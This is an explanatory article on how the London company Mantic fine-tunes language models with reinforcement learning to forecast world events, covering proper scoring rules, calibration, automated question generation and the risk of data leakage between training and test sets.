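# How Mantic trains language models to forecast world events, and how close AI forecasters are to superforecasters

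## Mantic, Tinker and the task of forecasting world events

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of using research and reasoning to estimate the probabilities of future events, in fields such as geopolitics and business where there is often too little data for a statistical model. Until recently, only people did it well. Mantic, a London company, trains large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to do it, using Tinker, a training service from the US company Thinking Machines Lab. Mantic explained its approach in two guest posts on Thinking Machines Lab's website, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (19 March 2026) and *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (24 November 2026). The March post opens with the claim that the best AI systems are getting close to the accuracy of superforecasters, people with top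 records in forecasting tournaments.

### What a judgmental forecast looks like

In the autumn of 2025, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus were forecasting whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026. There is no data series on American attacks on Venezuela to extrapolate from, so a forecaster has to read about the naval build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the state of the Venezuelan economy, consider how often such stand-offs end in force, and combine all of this into a single probability.

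According to Mantic's home page, *The world's most accurate AI predictions*, its system's forecast was around 30% from mid-September and reached 54% by mid-October, as US forces continued to strike boats that they linked to Venezuela. The pooled forecast of Metaculus users rose from about 20% to about 40% in mid-October and about 50% late in the month. Once the outcome was known, the question was settled, or "resolved", as yes. This is one of seven examples that Mantic chose to display, and in all seven its forecast leaned further towards what happened than the Metaculus crowd's did. The examples illustrate the task well, but they aren't a reliable measure of accuracy because Mantic selected them.

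The Venezuela question is binary, meaning it resolves yes or no, so a forecast is a single probability. A forecast for a numerical question is a probability distribution over the possible values. For example, before Taiwan's recall votes of July 2025, Mantic's system had to forecast how many legislators would lose their seats. Its central estimate was four, with a 50% chance that the number would fall between two and seven and a 10% chance that it would be zero. No legislators lost their seats. The March post is about binary questions, while the November post is mostly about numerical ones.

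### Superforecasters, Metaculus and the prediction markets

The human standard for forecasting comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over about two decades he collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and on average they did little better than crude rules such as "nothing will change". In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a four-year tournament in which university teams competed to forecast the answers to hundreds of questions about world affairs. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored each of them. After each year the project took roughly the top 2%, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together.

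A high score over one year could be luck, so the following year's results are important evidence of skill. Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next. If the scores had been pure luck, about 2% would have. Tetlock identified superforecasters by their record alone, and most earned their records by reading carefully and making frequent small revisions, with little formal modelling. Press coverage of AI forecasting sometimes uses the term loosely. UKTN (2025), reporting Mantic's launch, described a superforecaster as someone who calculates probabilities from statistical analysis.

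Most of the contests between people and AI systems have taken place on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its users submit probabilities with no money at stake. The site scores these forecasts after the questions resolve and publishes a pooled forecast called the community prediction. It runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which amateurs, professionals and AI systems compete, and a separate series of benchmark tournaments for AI. Metaculus also selects Pro Forecasters based on their track records. They are a different group from Tetlock's superforecasters, though the two are easily confused. Mantic's claim on its home page that it beat six pro forecasters in the autumn 2025 Cup refers to the Metaculus group.

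Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade on future events for money. A typical contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Fortune (2026) treated the two as the industry leaders in a report on Pascal, a smaller rival that tries to attract professional traders.

All these sources of forecasts have limited coverage. By the estimate in Thinking Machines Lab's November post, the major markets carry only about 1,000 interesting questions on global issues, excluding sports, cryptocurrency and bets on what someone will say. Someone with a different question can hire superforecasters, but the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) pointed out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. These limits make up most of the commercial case for automation,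 because a machine only as good as an expert would still be useful if it could answer any question within minutes.

### The company

Toby Shevlane and Ben Day founded Mantic in 2024. Shevlane, the chief executive, spent two and a half years at Google DeepMind, where he co-led a team that tested the Gemini models for dual-use capabilities, which can serve harmful as well as legitimate ends. His Oxford doctorate was on how AI developers decide whether to release their models. Day, the chief technology officer, has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and previously worked on AI for steel production. The company came out of stealth in August 2025 with $4 million from investors including the venture firm Episode 1 and the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025).

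Mantic raised a larger round of $25 million on 18 September 2026, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026). Radical Ventures led the round, and the other investors included Microsoft's venture fund M12, Balderton Capital, DRW and Thinking Machines Lab. Eclibra is a Russian-language site and the article's listed author is an AI agent, so these details deserve some caution. If they are right, Thinking Machines Lab owns a stake in Mantic, in addition to publishing both of its posts and selling it the training service.

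Mantic's intended users are executives, traders, investors, risk teams and policymakers. It offers them forecasts from a week to a year ahead, but its home page does not name any customers.

Most AI forecasters use a general-purpose model without further training. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) described the usual design as a frontier model (one of the strongest general-purpose models at the time) inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process. Mantic's 2025 tournament entries worked this way. The two posts describe a further step, in which Mantic trains the model itself.

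### Training, in plain words

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on a huge amount of text. Given a forecasting question, it writes out some reasoning piece by piece and ends with a probability as its forecast.

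Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of a finished model and adapts them to a narrower task. Mantic does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own complete attempts (called rollouts), the trainer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. For example, the model might answer the Venezuela question eight times, with probabilities from 20% to 70%. The attack happens, so the 70% attempt scores best. The update then makes reasoning like that used in the 70% attempt slightly more likely, and reasoning like that used in the 20% attempt slightly less likely. The trainer needs only the outcome to score the attempts, so nobody has to write out correct reasoning for the model to copy. The weakness of this method is that unlikely events sometimes happen, and then the worse forecast gets the higher reward.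 Such accidents should mostly cancel out over thousands of questions, but they make the learning signal noisy.

This procedure needs questions that have already resolved, but only after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data end. A model whose data end in 2024, for example, still has to forecast an event in 2025, even though its trainer can look up the outcome. Mantic drew the training questions for its March model from between August 2024 and December 2025, after that model's cutoff. With earlier questions, the model might have remembered the answers, and training would have rewarded it for recall.

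### What Tinker does

Training a model of this size takes a cluster of specialised processors and a lot of engineering to keep them working together. Tinker, a service Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, handles this for the user. The user picks a model from a menu and writes ordinary Python code that specifies the data, the reward, the sequence of training steps and settings such as how many attempts the model makes at each question. When the code calls for it, Thinking Machines Lab generates the attempts, works out how the weights should change, and applies and saves the changes, all on its own machines. Mantic supplies the questions, the research tools and the scoring rule.

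Mantic has given several reasons for choosing Tinker. Reinforcement learning software often generates text with one program and updates the weights with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same words, which distorts the updates. According to Thinking Machines Lab's March post, Mantic found this mismatch smaller on Tinker than in common open-source set-ups. By November, Mantic was running thousands of attempts at once. It said experiments ran three times as fast because of Tinker's asynchronous training, which starts new attempts before the updates from earlier ones have finished. Mantic also cited cost. These reasons appeared on the vendor's own site, which is unlikely to publish a customer's complaints.

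### The two posts

The posts describe different models that do different jobs, and their similar titles make them easy to confuse.

| | March post | November post |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* | *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* |
| Date | 19 March 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Authors | Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and Mantic | The Mantic team, with Thinking Machines Lab |
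| Model trained | gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab |
| The model's job | Predict, using research that other AI agents prepared | Do the research and predict |
| Training questions | About 10,000, binary | A pool of 45,000, mainly numerical |
| Test questions | Binary questions from a Metaculus AI tournament of spring 2025 | 200 numerical questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and Mantic |
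| Headline result | Marginally ahead of the best general-purpose models in the test | About as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast |

The headline results in the two posts cannot be compared directly, so the difference between them does not show how much Mantic improved from March to November. The tests used different question formats and different versions of the score. The competition had also changed, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the leading rival in March and far stronger models were commercially available by November.

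The March post's claim about approaching superforecaster-level accuracy covers only geopolitics and current affairs. The post supports it with a note citing a 2026 Polymarket article titled "It's over". This is weak support, since Polymarket is a prediction market company with an interest in the subject. The post's experiments do not test the claim, because they compare the fine-tuned model with other language models and never with superforecasters. The post also charts human and AI scores in the Metaculus Cup, where Mantic's entry did well in autumn 2025, but that entry used models without fine-tuning.

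The November post also reports that two AI systems, including Mantic's, finished ahead of all 600-plus human entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. It cites *The Economist*, whose report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), likewise describes the result as the first AI victory in the Cup. The agent described in the post cannot have been the system that competed, because Mantic built it from Inkling 2 Small, whose training data run past the end of the summer, to a knowledge cutoff of 15 September 2026.

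People outside the company have changed their minds over the same period. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) recalled arguing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now judged them close. He works with Preseen, a competitor of Mantic's, so he too has a stake in AI forecasting, but not in Mantic getting credit for it.

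Mantic trains its model with reinforcement learning, which requires a reward, so it first needs a score that favours honest probabilities. It then needs thousands of resolved questions to apply the score to and, for each question, the evidence that was available when somebody might have asked it. After that, Mantic can train the model. The last step is to combine the forecasts of several models. In Mantic's March tests, the combined forecasts beat any single model, including the fine-tuned one.

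## Scoring a probability forecast

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the American attack on Venezuela doesn't show that Mantic's forecast of 54% was the right probability. The attack is also consistent with a forecast of 20%, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. We can't repeat the autumn of 2025 to see how often an attack would follow.

Luck starts to average out over many questions. Suppose every question in a set has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 90%. On any single question, the 90% forecaster is more likely to score better, because yes is the likelier answer and they gave it a higher probability. But when the answer is no, they miss by more. If the score is the squared size of the miss, the 70% forecaster has a 62% chance of being strictly ahead after 10 questions and about a 98%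 chance after 100.

That is a large difference in skill. If the bolder forecaster had said 75%, it would take about 1,400 questions to reach the same 98%. These figures also assume that the questions are independent, but forecasts on ten questions about one war can easily all be wrong together. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores, and accepting that there will sometimes be too little data to rank them.

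### The Brier score and the log score

An obvious way to score a forecast is by the probability it gave to what happened, but this rewards forecasters for rounding every belief to 0% or 100%. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. A forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72 points, one who says 5% averages 0.80, and one who says 0% averages 0.83.

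Gaming of this kind worried the meteorologist Glenn Brier. As Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, pointed out, a weather forecaster may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. The score that Brier proposed is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If q is the stated probability of yes, then:

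Brier score = (1 − q)² if the answer is yes, and q² if it is no.

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every number. Some publications still use it, so it is worth checking the scale before comparing Brier scores from different places.)

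The main alternative is the log score. If p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, meaning q after a yes and 1 − q after a no, then:

log score = ln p

Here higher is better, and the maximum is 0.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probability. The proof for a yes/no question takes only a few lines. Let t be the true probability of yes. The expected Brier score is

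t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q²

and its derivative with respect to q is

−2t(1 − q) + 2(1 − t)q = 2(q − t).

This is negative when q is below t and positive when q is above it, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at q = t. The expected score also equals t(1 − t) + (q − t)², a split that Dawid and Musio (2014) give in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. The t(1 − t) part comes from the event's uncertainty, and no forecaster who knows only t can reduce it. The (q − t)² part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability.

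For the log score, the expected value is

t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q)

and the derivative is

t/q − (1 − t)/(1 − q) = (t − q) / (q(1 − q)).

This is positive when q is below t and negative when q is above t, so the expected score is highest at q = t. In both cases t is the only optimum, so the scores are *strictly* proper.

The proof also works if t is the probability the forecaster believes, rather than a "true probability", which may seem an odd idea for a one-off event like the Venezuela attack. The same algebra then shows that forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe.

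Although both scores favour honesty, they treat a confident miss very differently:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster almost equally for giving 1% or 0.1% to something that happened. Under the log score, the penalty rises by 2.3 each time that probability falls by a factor of ten, without limit. A single forecast of 0% on something that happens therefore makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite, and no later forecasts can lower it.

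The difference matters most for rare events. If an event has a true chance of 0.1%, a forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better Brier score on average than one who says 0.3%, because 0 is closer to 0.1 than 0.3 is. But the first forecaster's expected log score is minus infinity. Serafini and colleagues observe that the log score depends on the ratio between two forecasts, while the Brier score depends on their absolute difference. The log score is the better measure here for anyone insuring against the event, because they could use an estimate of 0.3% but relying on 0% would be disastrous.

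Both scores are widely used. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. In its March work, Mantic trained its model on the Brier score, partly because that score has a limited range, and tested it on a version of the log score.

### What Mantic's baseline scores mean

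That version is Metaculus' baseline score. Log scores are always negative on yes/no questions, which people find confusing, so Metaculus rescales them:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, and a forecast of 100% that turns out right scores 100. A negative score means the forecaster would have done better to say 50%. Metaculus only accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the lowest possible score on one question is −897.

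The FAQ's worked example gives a feel for the scale. A forecaster who believes that an event is 80% likely, and says so, gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of +28. If they exaggerate to 90%, the expected score falls to +21. At 99% it is −34, worse than saying 50%. (Under the Brier score, claiming 99% in this situation would still beat saying 50%, by about 0.20 to 0.25.)

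In the March post, Thinking Machines Lab reported that training raised the average baseline score of Mantic's model, gpt-oss-120b, from 38.6 to 45.8. Since these are averages of logarithms, they convert directly into a geometric mean, the average found by multiplying n numbers together and taking the nth root. The last column below is a calculation from the published scores:

| Forecast on the March test questions | Average baseline score | Geometric-mean probability given to what happened |
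|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0 | 50% |
| 18.8% on every question | 22.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 | 69% |

So training raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct answer from about 65% to about 69%. This doesn't mean the model was right 69% of the time. A single bad miss also lowers a geometric mean sharply. If nine forecasts give the right answer 90% and a tenth gives it 1%, their geometric mean is only 57%, though their ordinary average is 81%.

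The second row of the table is a useful check on how much of the score takes any skill. In the previous quarter's tournament, 18.8% of the equivalent questions had resolved yes, and Thinking Machines Lab reported what would happen if a forecaster simply repeated that number. Such a forecaster scores 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.188) = −141 on each question that resolves yes and 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.812) = +70 on each that resolves no. If y is the share of questions that resolved yes, the average is

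−141y + 70(1 − y) = 22.3

which gives y ≈ 0.23. About 23% of the test questions must have resolved yes. The post doesn't state this share, so it too is a calculation from the published figures, but it is close to the 20% that Metaculus reported for all yes/no questions in the same tournament. The low share is unsurprising given what the questions were like. The list that enjeeneer (2026) posted on GitHub includes whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon, whether Germany would ban the AfD party and whether Scotland would set a date for an independence referendum, all within about two months.

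A forecaster who knew only the 23% in advance would have scored about 23 by predicting it on every question, about half of the trained model's 45.8. The model was about 16 points above that score before training and about 23 points above it afterward, so the gain from training is proportionally larger against this benchmark than against the zero that Metaculus uses.

Baseline scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some sets are harder. Even a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0 on questions that are truly 50–50. In late 2024, for example, the bots' baseline scores on Metaculus fell from one quarter to the next. Metaculus believed the bots had improved, and attributed the drop to having deliberately asked more uncertain questions.

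For numerical questions, where the answer can be any number in a range, the probability of any exact value is zero, so Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability *density* at the outcome, which is the height of the forecast curve at that point. The density can exceed 1, so this log score can be positive and in theory has no maximum. For the numerical questions in the November post, Thinking Machines Lab gives average log scores without the baseline rescaling. The earlier conversion into percentages doesn't work for these scores.

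### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to act on the forecasts, but a calibrated forecaster can still be useless.

Anna and Ben forecast the same 100 questions, 20 of which resolve yes. Anna says 20% on every one. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts tell her client nothing about which events to prepare for. Ben says 80% on 20 of the questions, and 16 of those events happen. He says 5% on the other 80, and 4 of those happen. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but he has separated likely events from unlikely ones, an ability often called discrimination.

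Proper scores reflect both qualities. Anna's average Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.07, while their average baseline scores are about 28 and 63. For the Brier score, the relationship is exact if the forecasts fall into groups that share a stated probability:

average Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base-rate uncertainty is the share of yes answers times the share of no answers, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast probability for each group and the share of events in that group that happened. It is 0 for both Anna and Ben. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share of events that happened in each group and the share that happened overall. It is 0 for Anna, who has only one group, and 0.09 for Ben, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

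The opposite failing is also common. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on only half of the occasions given a chance of 80% or more, and on 7% of those given less than 20%. The forecasters were badly overconfident about rain, but they could tell wet periods from dry ones. Their client could fix most of the problem by reading "80% or more" as "about 50%". No such correction would make Anna's forecasts useful. So when an AI forecaster improves with training, it helps to know how much of the gain is better calibration, which a simple adjustment might have achieved, and how much is better discrimination.

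### Scores for comparing forecasters

Tournaments need a score that works when some questions are much harder than others. Metaculus uses the peer score, which is the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. This is the same as

peer score = 100 × ln(p / g)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to it. For example, if three people say 80%, 60% and 40% and the answer is yes, their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't drag everyone down.

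Peer scores are hard to compare across tournaments because they depend on the competition. The same forecasts will earn more against weak bots than against professionals, so a +15 in one tournament may reflect less skill than a +5 in another. An ordinary peer score averages over the whole period when the question was open, which favours people who forecast early and update promptly. Metaculus's AI tournaments use a *spot* peer score, which counts only the forecasts standing at one moment.

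Under the current rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, tournaments rank entrants by the sum of their peer scores, with less weight on questions closely related to others. A skipped question counts as 0. An entrant who does very well on a few questions can therefore finish below one who does fairly well on all of them. Ranking also slightly weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities, since someone who cares only about coming first may gain by giving more extreme probabilities than they believe and hoping to be lucky. Metaculus considers its method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

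The head-to-head score, a spot peer score with only two sides, is the most useful number for comparing AI systems with people. Metaculus explains in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* that the bots' score on a question that resolves yes is 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability). Zero means the two sides were equally accurate, and a negative average means the Pros were better.

These scores also translate easily into differences in probability. On 55 yes/no questions in the spring 2025 tournament, the pooled forecast of ten leading bots averaged −14.8 against the pooled forecast of ten Pro Forecasters. The bots typically gave about 14% less probability to what happened, for instance 60% where the Pros gave 70%. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus reported an average of −2.51 on yes/no questions, which means about 2.5% less probability.

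Head-to-head scores use natural logarithms and baseline scores use base 2, so one baseline point equals about 0.69 head-to-head points. The 7.2 baseline points that Mantic gained from training therefore equal about 5 head-to-head points, a third of the gap between bots and Pros on yes/no questions in the tournament from which Mantic drew its test questions. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because Mantic used a different selection of those questions and the Pros never competed against its model.

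## Building training questions whose answers are known

To train on these scores, Mantic needs thousands of questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't already know the answers. The supply depends on how much time has passed since the cutoff. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card, gpt-oss-120b has a cutoff of June 2024, which gave Mantic about a year and a half of later events for its March model. Inkling 2 Small, the November model, has a cutoff of 15 September 2026, only ten weeks before the November post.

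Anyone training a newer model will usually face a short window like this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the gap between a model's cutoff and its release has been shrinking. A short window also rules out long-range questions, since a question about events six months away can't resolve within ten weeks.

### Why Mantic writes its own questions

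Language models wrote the roughly 10,000 yes/no questions for Mantic's March model and the pool of 45,000 mostly numerical questions for its November model.

Forecasting sites look like an easier source, but few of their questions are suitable. Mantic counted the numerical questions that resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, and Thinking Machines Lab published how many survived each filter:

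| What Mantic removed | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 848,000 |
| Duplicates | about 304,000 |
| Off-topic questions (sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices) | about 6,600 |
| Low-quality questions (what someone will say, video views, next-day prices) | about 3,900 |

Fewer than one question in 200 remained after filtering. The topic filter was the strictest step, removing 98% of the questions left after deduplication. Questions about next-day prices are poor training material because research and judgment can rarely beat the market price, so the scores are mostly luck.

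A few thousand questions are enough to test a forecaster. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Mantic wanted far more for training, so it generated questions from the news. One example asks how many vessels remain in the Persian Gulf, according to the latest figure Japan's Foreign Ministry has reported by 30 June 2026.

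### How a program writes and resolves questions

Thinking Machines Lab's accounts of the two question sets don't include an error rate for Mantic's pipeline, but they liken it to two published systems. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe the more elaborate one, which works in five steps:

1. The team collected 2,500 "seeds", pieces of text that supply a subject. About 2,000 were news articles, and the other 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies.
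2. For each seed, an agent (here, a language model that can search the web) proposed between one and seven rough questions. In earlier experiments without search, models had proposed questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025 when it had already moved to 2026.
3. Another agent rewrote each rough question with precise resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 questions.
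4. More agents graded the results. A question needed the top grade on three counts: overall quality, lack of ambiguity, and whether an agent could resolve it from the web.
5. Software grouped questions with similar text, and a language model looked for true duplicates within each group. After the grading and this last check, 1,499 questions were left, about one in nine.

The team generated these questions in the days around 1 October 2025 and meant them to resolve by the end of December. In January, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up every answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties.

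An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The automated system had made four mistakes. Two answers were reversed, and two questions should have been annulled because they had no valid resolution. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

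Other experts rated the questions themselves less favorably, accepting about 75% of a sample of 149. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A language model had already given every question in the final set the top grade for clarity, so the automated graders must be more lenient than people.

Resolving a question carefully by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with AI assistance. At that rate, Mantic's 45,000 questions would take about 9,750 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. A company training at this scale has to resolve questions automatically and accept some of the resulting errors.

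Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoid waiting months for outcomes by starting in the past. They choose a past date and use only news articles published by then to generate yes/no questions about what will happen next. They exclude articles with missing or ambiguous dates. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then determines the outcomes from later news. It never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the training signal but don't systematically reward whatever the forecasting model tends to predict.

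This method produced 5,120 questions for training and 500 for testing. They report no error rate for the resolver, but they discard questions it can't resolve with high confidence. That should reduce mistakes, but it may also skew the set. News reports usually cover events that happen but may not mention ones that don't, so questions whose true answer was no could well be discarded more often.

### Separating training questions from test questions

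Thinking Machines Lab offers Tinker users a worked example of how to train a forecaster, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*. It isn't Mantic's code, and it uses a public set of prediction-market questions from Prophet Arena. But it sets out rules for dividing the data that make a useful standard for Mantic's runs:

- Events that closed before 20 October 2025 go into the training set. Events that the dataset first recorded on or after that date go into the validation set, which serves to test the model as training proceeds.
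- The recipe drops any event that was open across the dividing date. Of 869 events, 613 go to training and 207 to validation, and 49 are lost.
- All questions about one event stay on the same side. A football match between PSG and Real Madrid, for instance, produces three questions (a PSG win, a Real Madrid win and a tie), and a yes on one settles the other two.
- If the dataset has several snapshots of the same question, the recipe keeps the earliest, from when the least information was available.

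These rules leave 3,587 questions for training and 1,180 for validation, of which the recipe by default uses 1,024 and 256.

The rule about events that straddle the dividing date is easy to overlook. Turtel and colleagues split their questions by forecast date, using forecasts made up to 30 January 2025 for training and those made from 1 February for testing. Some of their questions are about events several weeks away, so some of the January training questions probably resolved in February, during the test period, and the Tinker recipe would have dropped these.

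The recipe has weaker evidence for the model's own cutoff. Its default model, Qwen3.8-27B, reportedly gives early 2025 when asked, but Thinking Machines notes that the model's publisher hasn't verified this. A model's answer is poor evidence of its cutoff, as Paleka and colleagues found when they tested a version of GPT-4o. It gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of later events. When they stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in the middle of that month. This may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a firm upper limit.

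### How questions go wrong

The football example also shows how vague a question can be. Its resolution criterion amounts to "this condition occurs: Real Madrid". A forecaster can guess that this means a win, but can't tell whether a win on penalties would count.

Even a precise question can get the wrong answer. One question in the Bosse set asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on search results, and finding no reports of new names doesn't show that there were none. Opus 4.5 did better on a similar question about transport grants, where it found archived copies of the official web page from the right period, while Gemini looked only at the current page.

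The effect of wrong answers on training is easy to work out if they are random. Suppose the true probability of an event is p, and the resolver reverses the answer with probability η. The chance that it records a yes is then

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = p + η(1 − 2p).

A proper score rewards the model for predicting what the resolver will record, so the model learns to state the probability of the recorded answer. Reversed answers made up 2% of the sample that the expert checked. With η at 2%, an event with a true chance of 1% is recorded as happening about 3% of the time, and a 99% event about 97% of the time, so the model learns to hedge on near-certainties. A 50% event is unaffected. Real errors are unlikely to be equally common in both directions, though. If a resolver mostly misses obscure events that did happen, the model will learn to underestimate how often obscure events happen.

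A worse problem is a question that gives away its own answer. In a set of questions that a language model had written from news reports, Paleka and colleagues came across one about whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. To see how common such hints were, they trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set, without giving it any news. It got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 55% on Metaculus questions. Freezing the news before writing the question, as Turtel and colleagues do, removes the most obvious hints of this kind.

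Choosing only questions that have already resolved can also give away the answer. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only as a yes, so if it appears in a set of resolved questions before 2036, the answer must be yes. Mantic's March questions ask whether something will happen before a date, so they would have this flaw if Mantic had included any whose deadline hadn't passed. A trainer can avoid the problem by keeping a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by now. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't mention in the March post whether Mantic did this.

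A model that learns to exploit hints will improve in training but do no better, or even worse, on real questions. *Curating the Future*, the paper on the OpenForesight question set, reports that training on its news questions without careful curation lowered performance. Mantic's results are reassuring because both of its models also improved on questions from public forecasting sites, where quirks of Mantic's own question-writing system shouldn't help.

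The last problem is that most of the answers are no. Only 29% of the Bosse questions resolved yes, close to the usual share on Metaculus. The team noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. Yet the models they tested gave yes an average probability between 37% and 42%. Such a model can improve its score by lowering all its probabilities, without getting better at telling which events will happen.

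In the Bosse results, calibration error makes up only about 10% to 15% of each model's Brier score, so even correcting it perfectly would have improved the scores modestly. Some of the 7.2-point gain of Mantic's March model may have come from learning that most things don't happen, but we can't estimate how much, because the post gives neither the share of yes answers in the training set nor the model's average forecast before and after training.

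### Do the dates work in Mantic's two runs?

The dates raise a different problem in each run:

| | March run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated cutoff | June 2024 | 15 September 2026 |
| Training questions | August 2024 to December 2025 | Include an example ending on 30 June 2026 |
| Test questions | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Forecast dates after 15 September 2026 |
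| Main concern | Some training questions come from during or after the test period | The model may remember some training answers |

In the March run, the original gpt-oss-120b's training data is very unlikely to have included the test answers, because the test began about nine months after the model's cutoff. But Mantic then trained the model on questions that run until six months after the test period ended.

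This could leak information even if no question appears in both sets. Suppose a test question is whether Germany will ban the AfD party in spring 2025, and a training question from that autumn comes with research describing the AfD as a legal party. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat the wording of successful attempts, including any facts they contain, so it could learn that there had been no ban. Paleka and colleagues warn more generally that training on some events can reveal the answers to questions about others.

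Any such leak would inflate the trained model's score of 45.8 and give it an unfair advantage over Gemini 3 Pro and the other frontier models, all of which had cutoffs before the tournament began. The trained model's lead was marginal, so even a small leak could account for it. The leak can't have affected the model's score of 38.6 before training, or Mantic's results in the 2025 Metaculus Cups, where it used models without fine-tuning.

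The leak probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Mantic also trained a version without the research or the special forecasting tools, and it gained only about 3 points. If the model were memorizing outcomes from the rewards, this version should have been able to do so too. But the test can't rule out a larger leak, because the model could also have absorbed facts from the research, which this version never saw.

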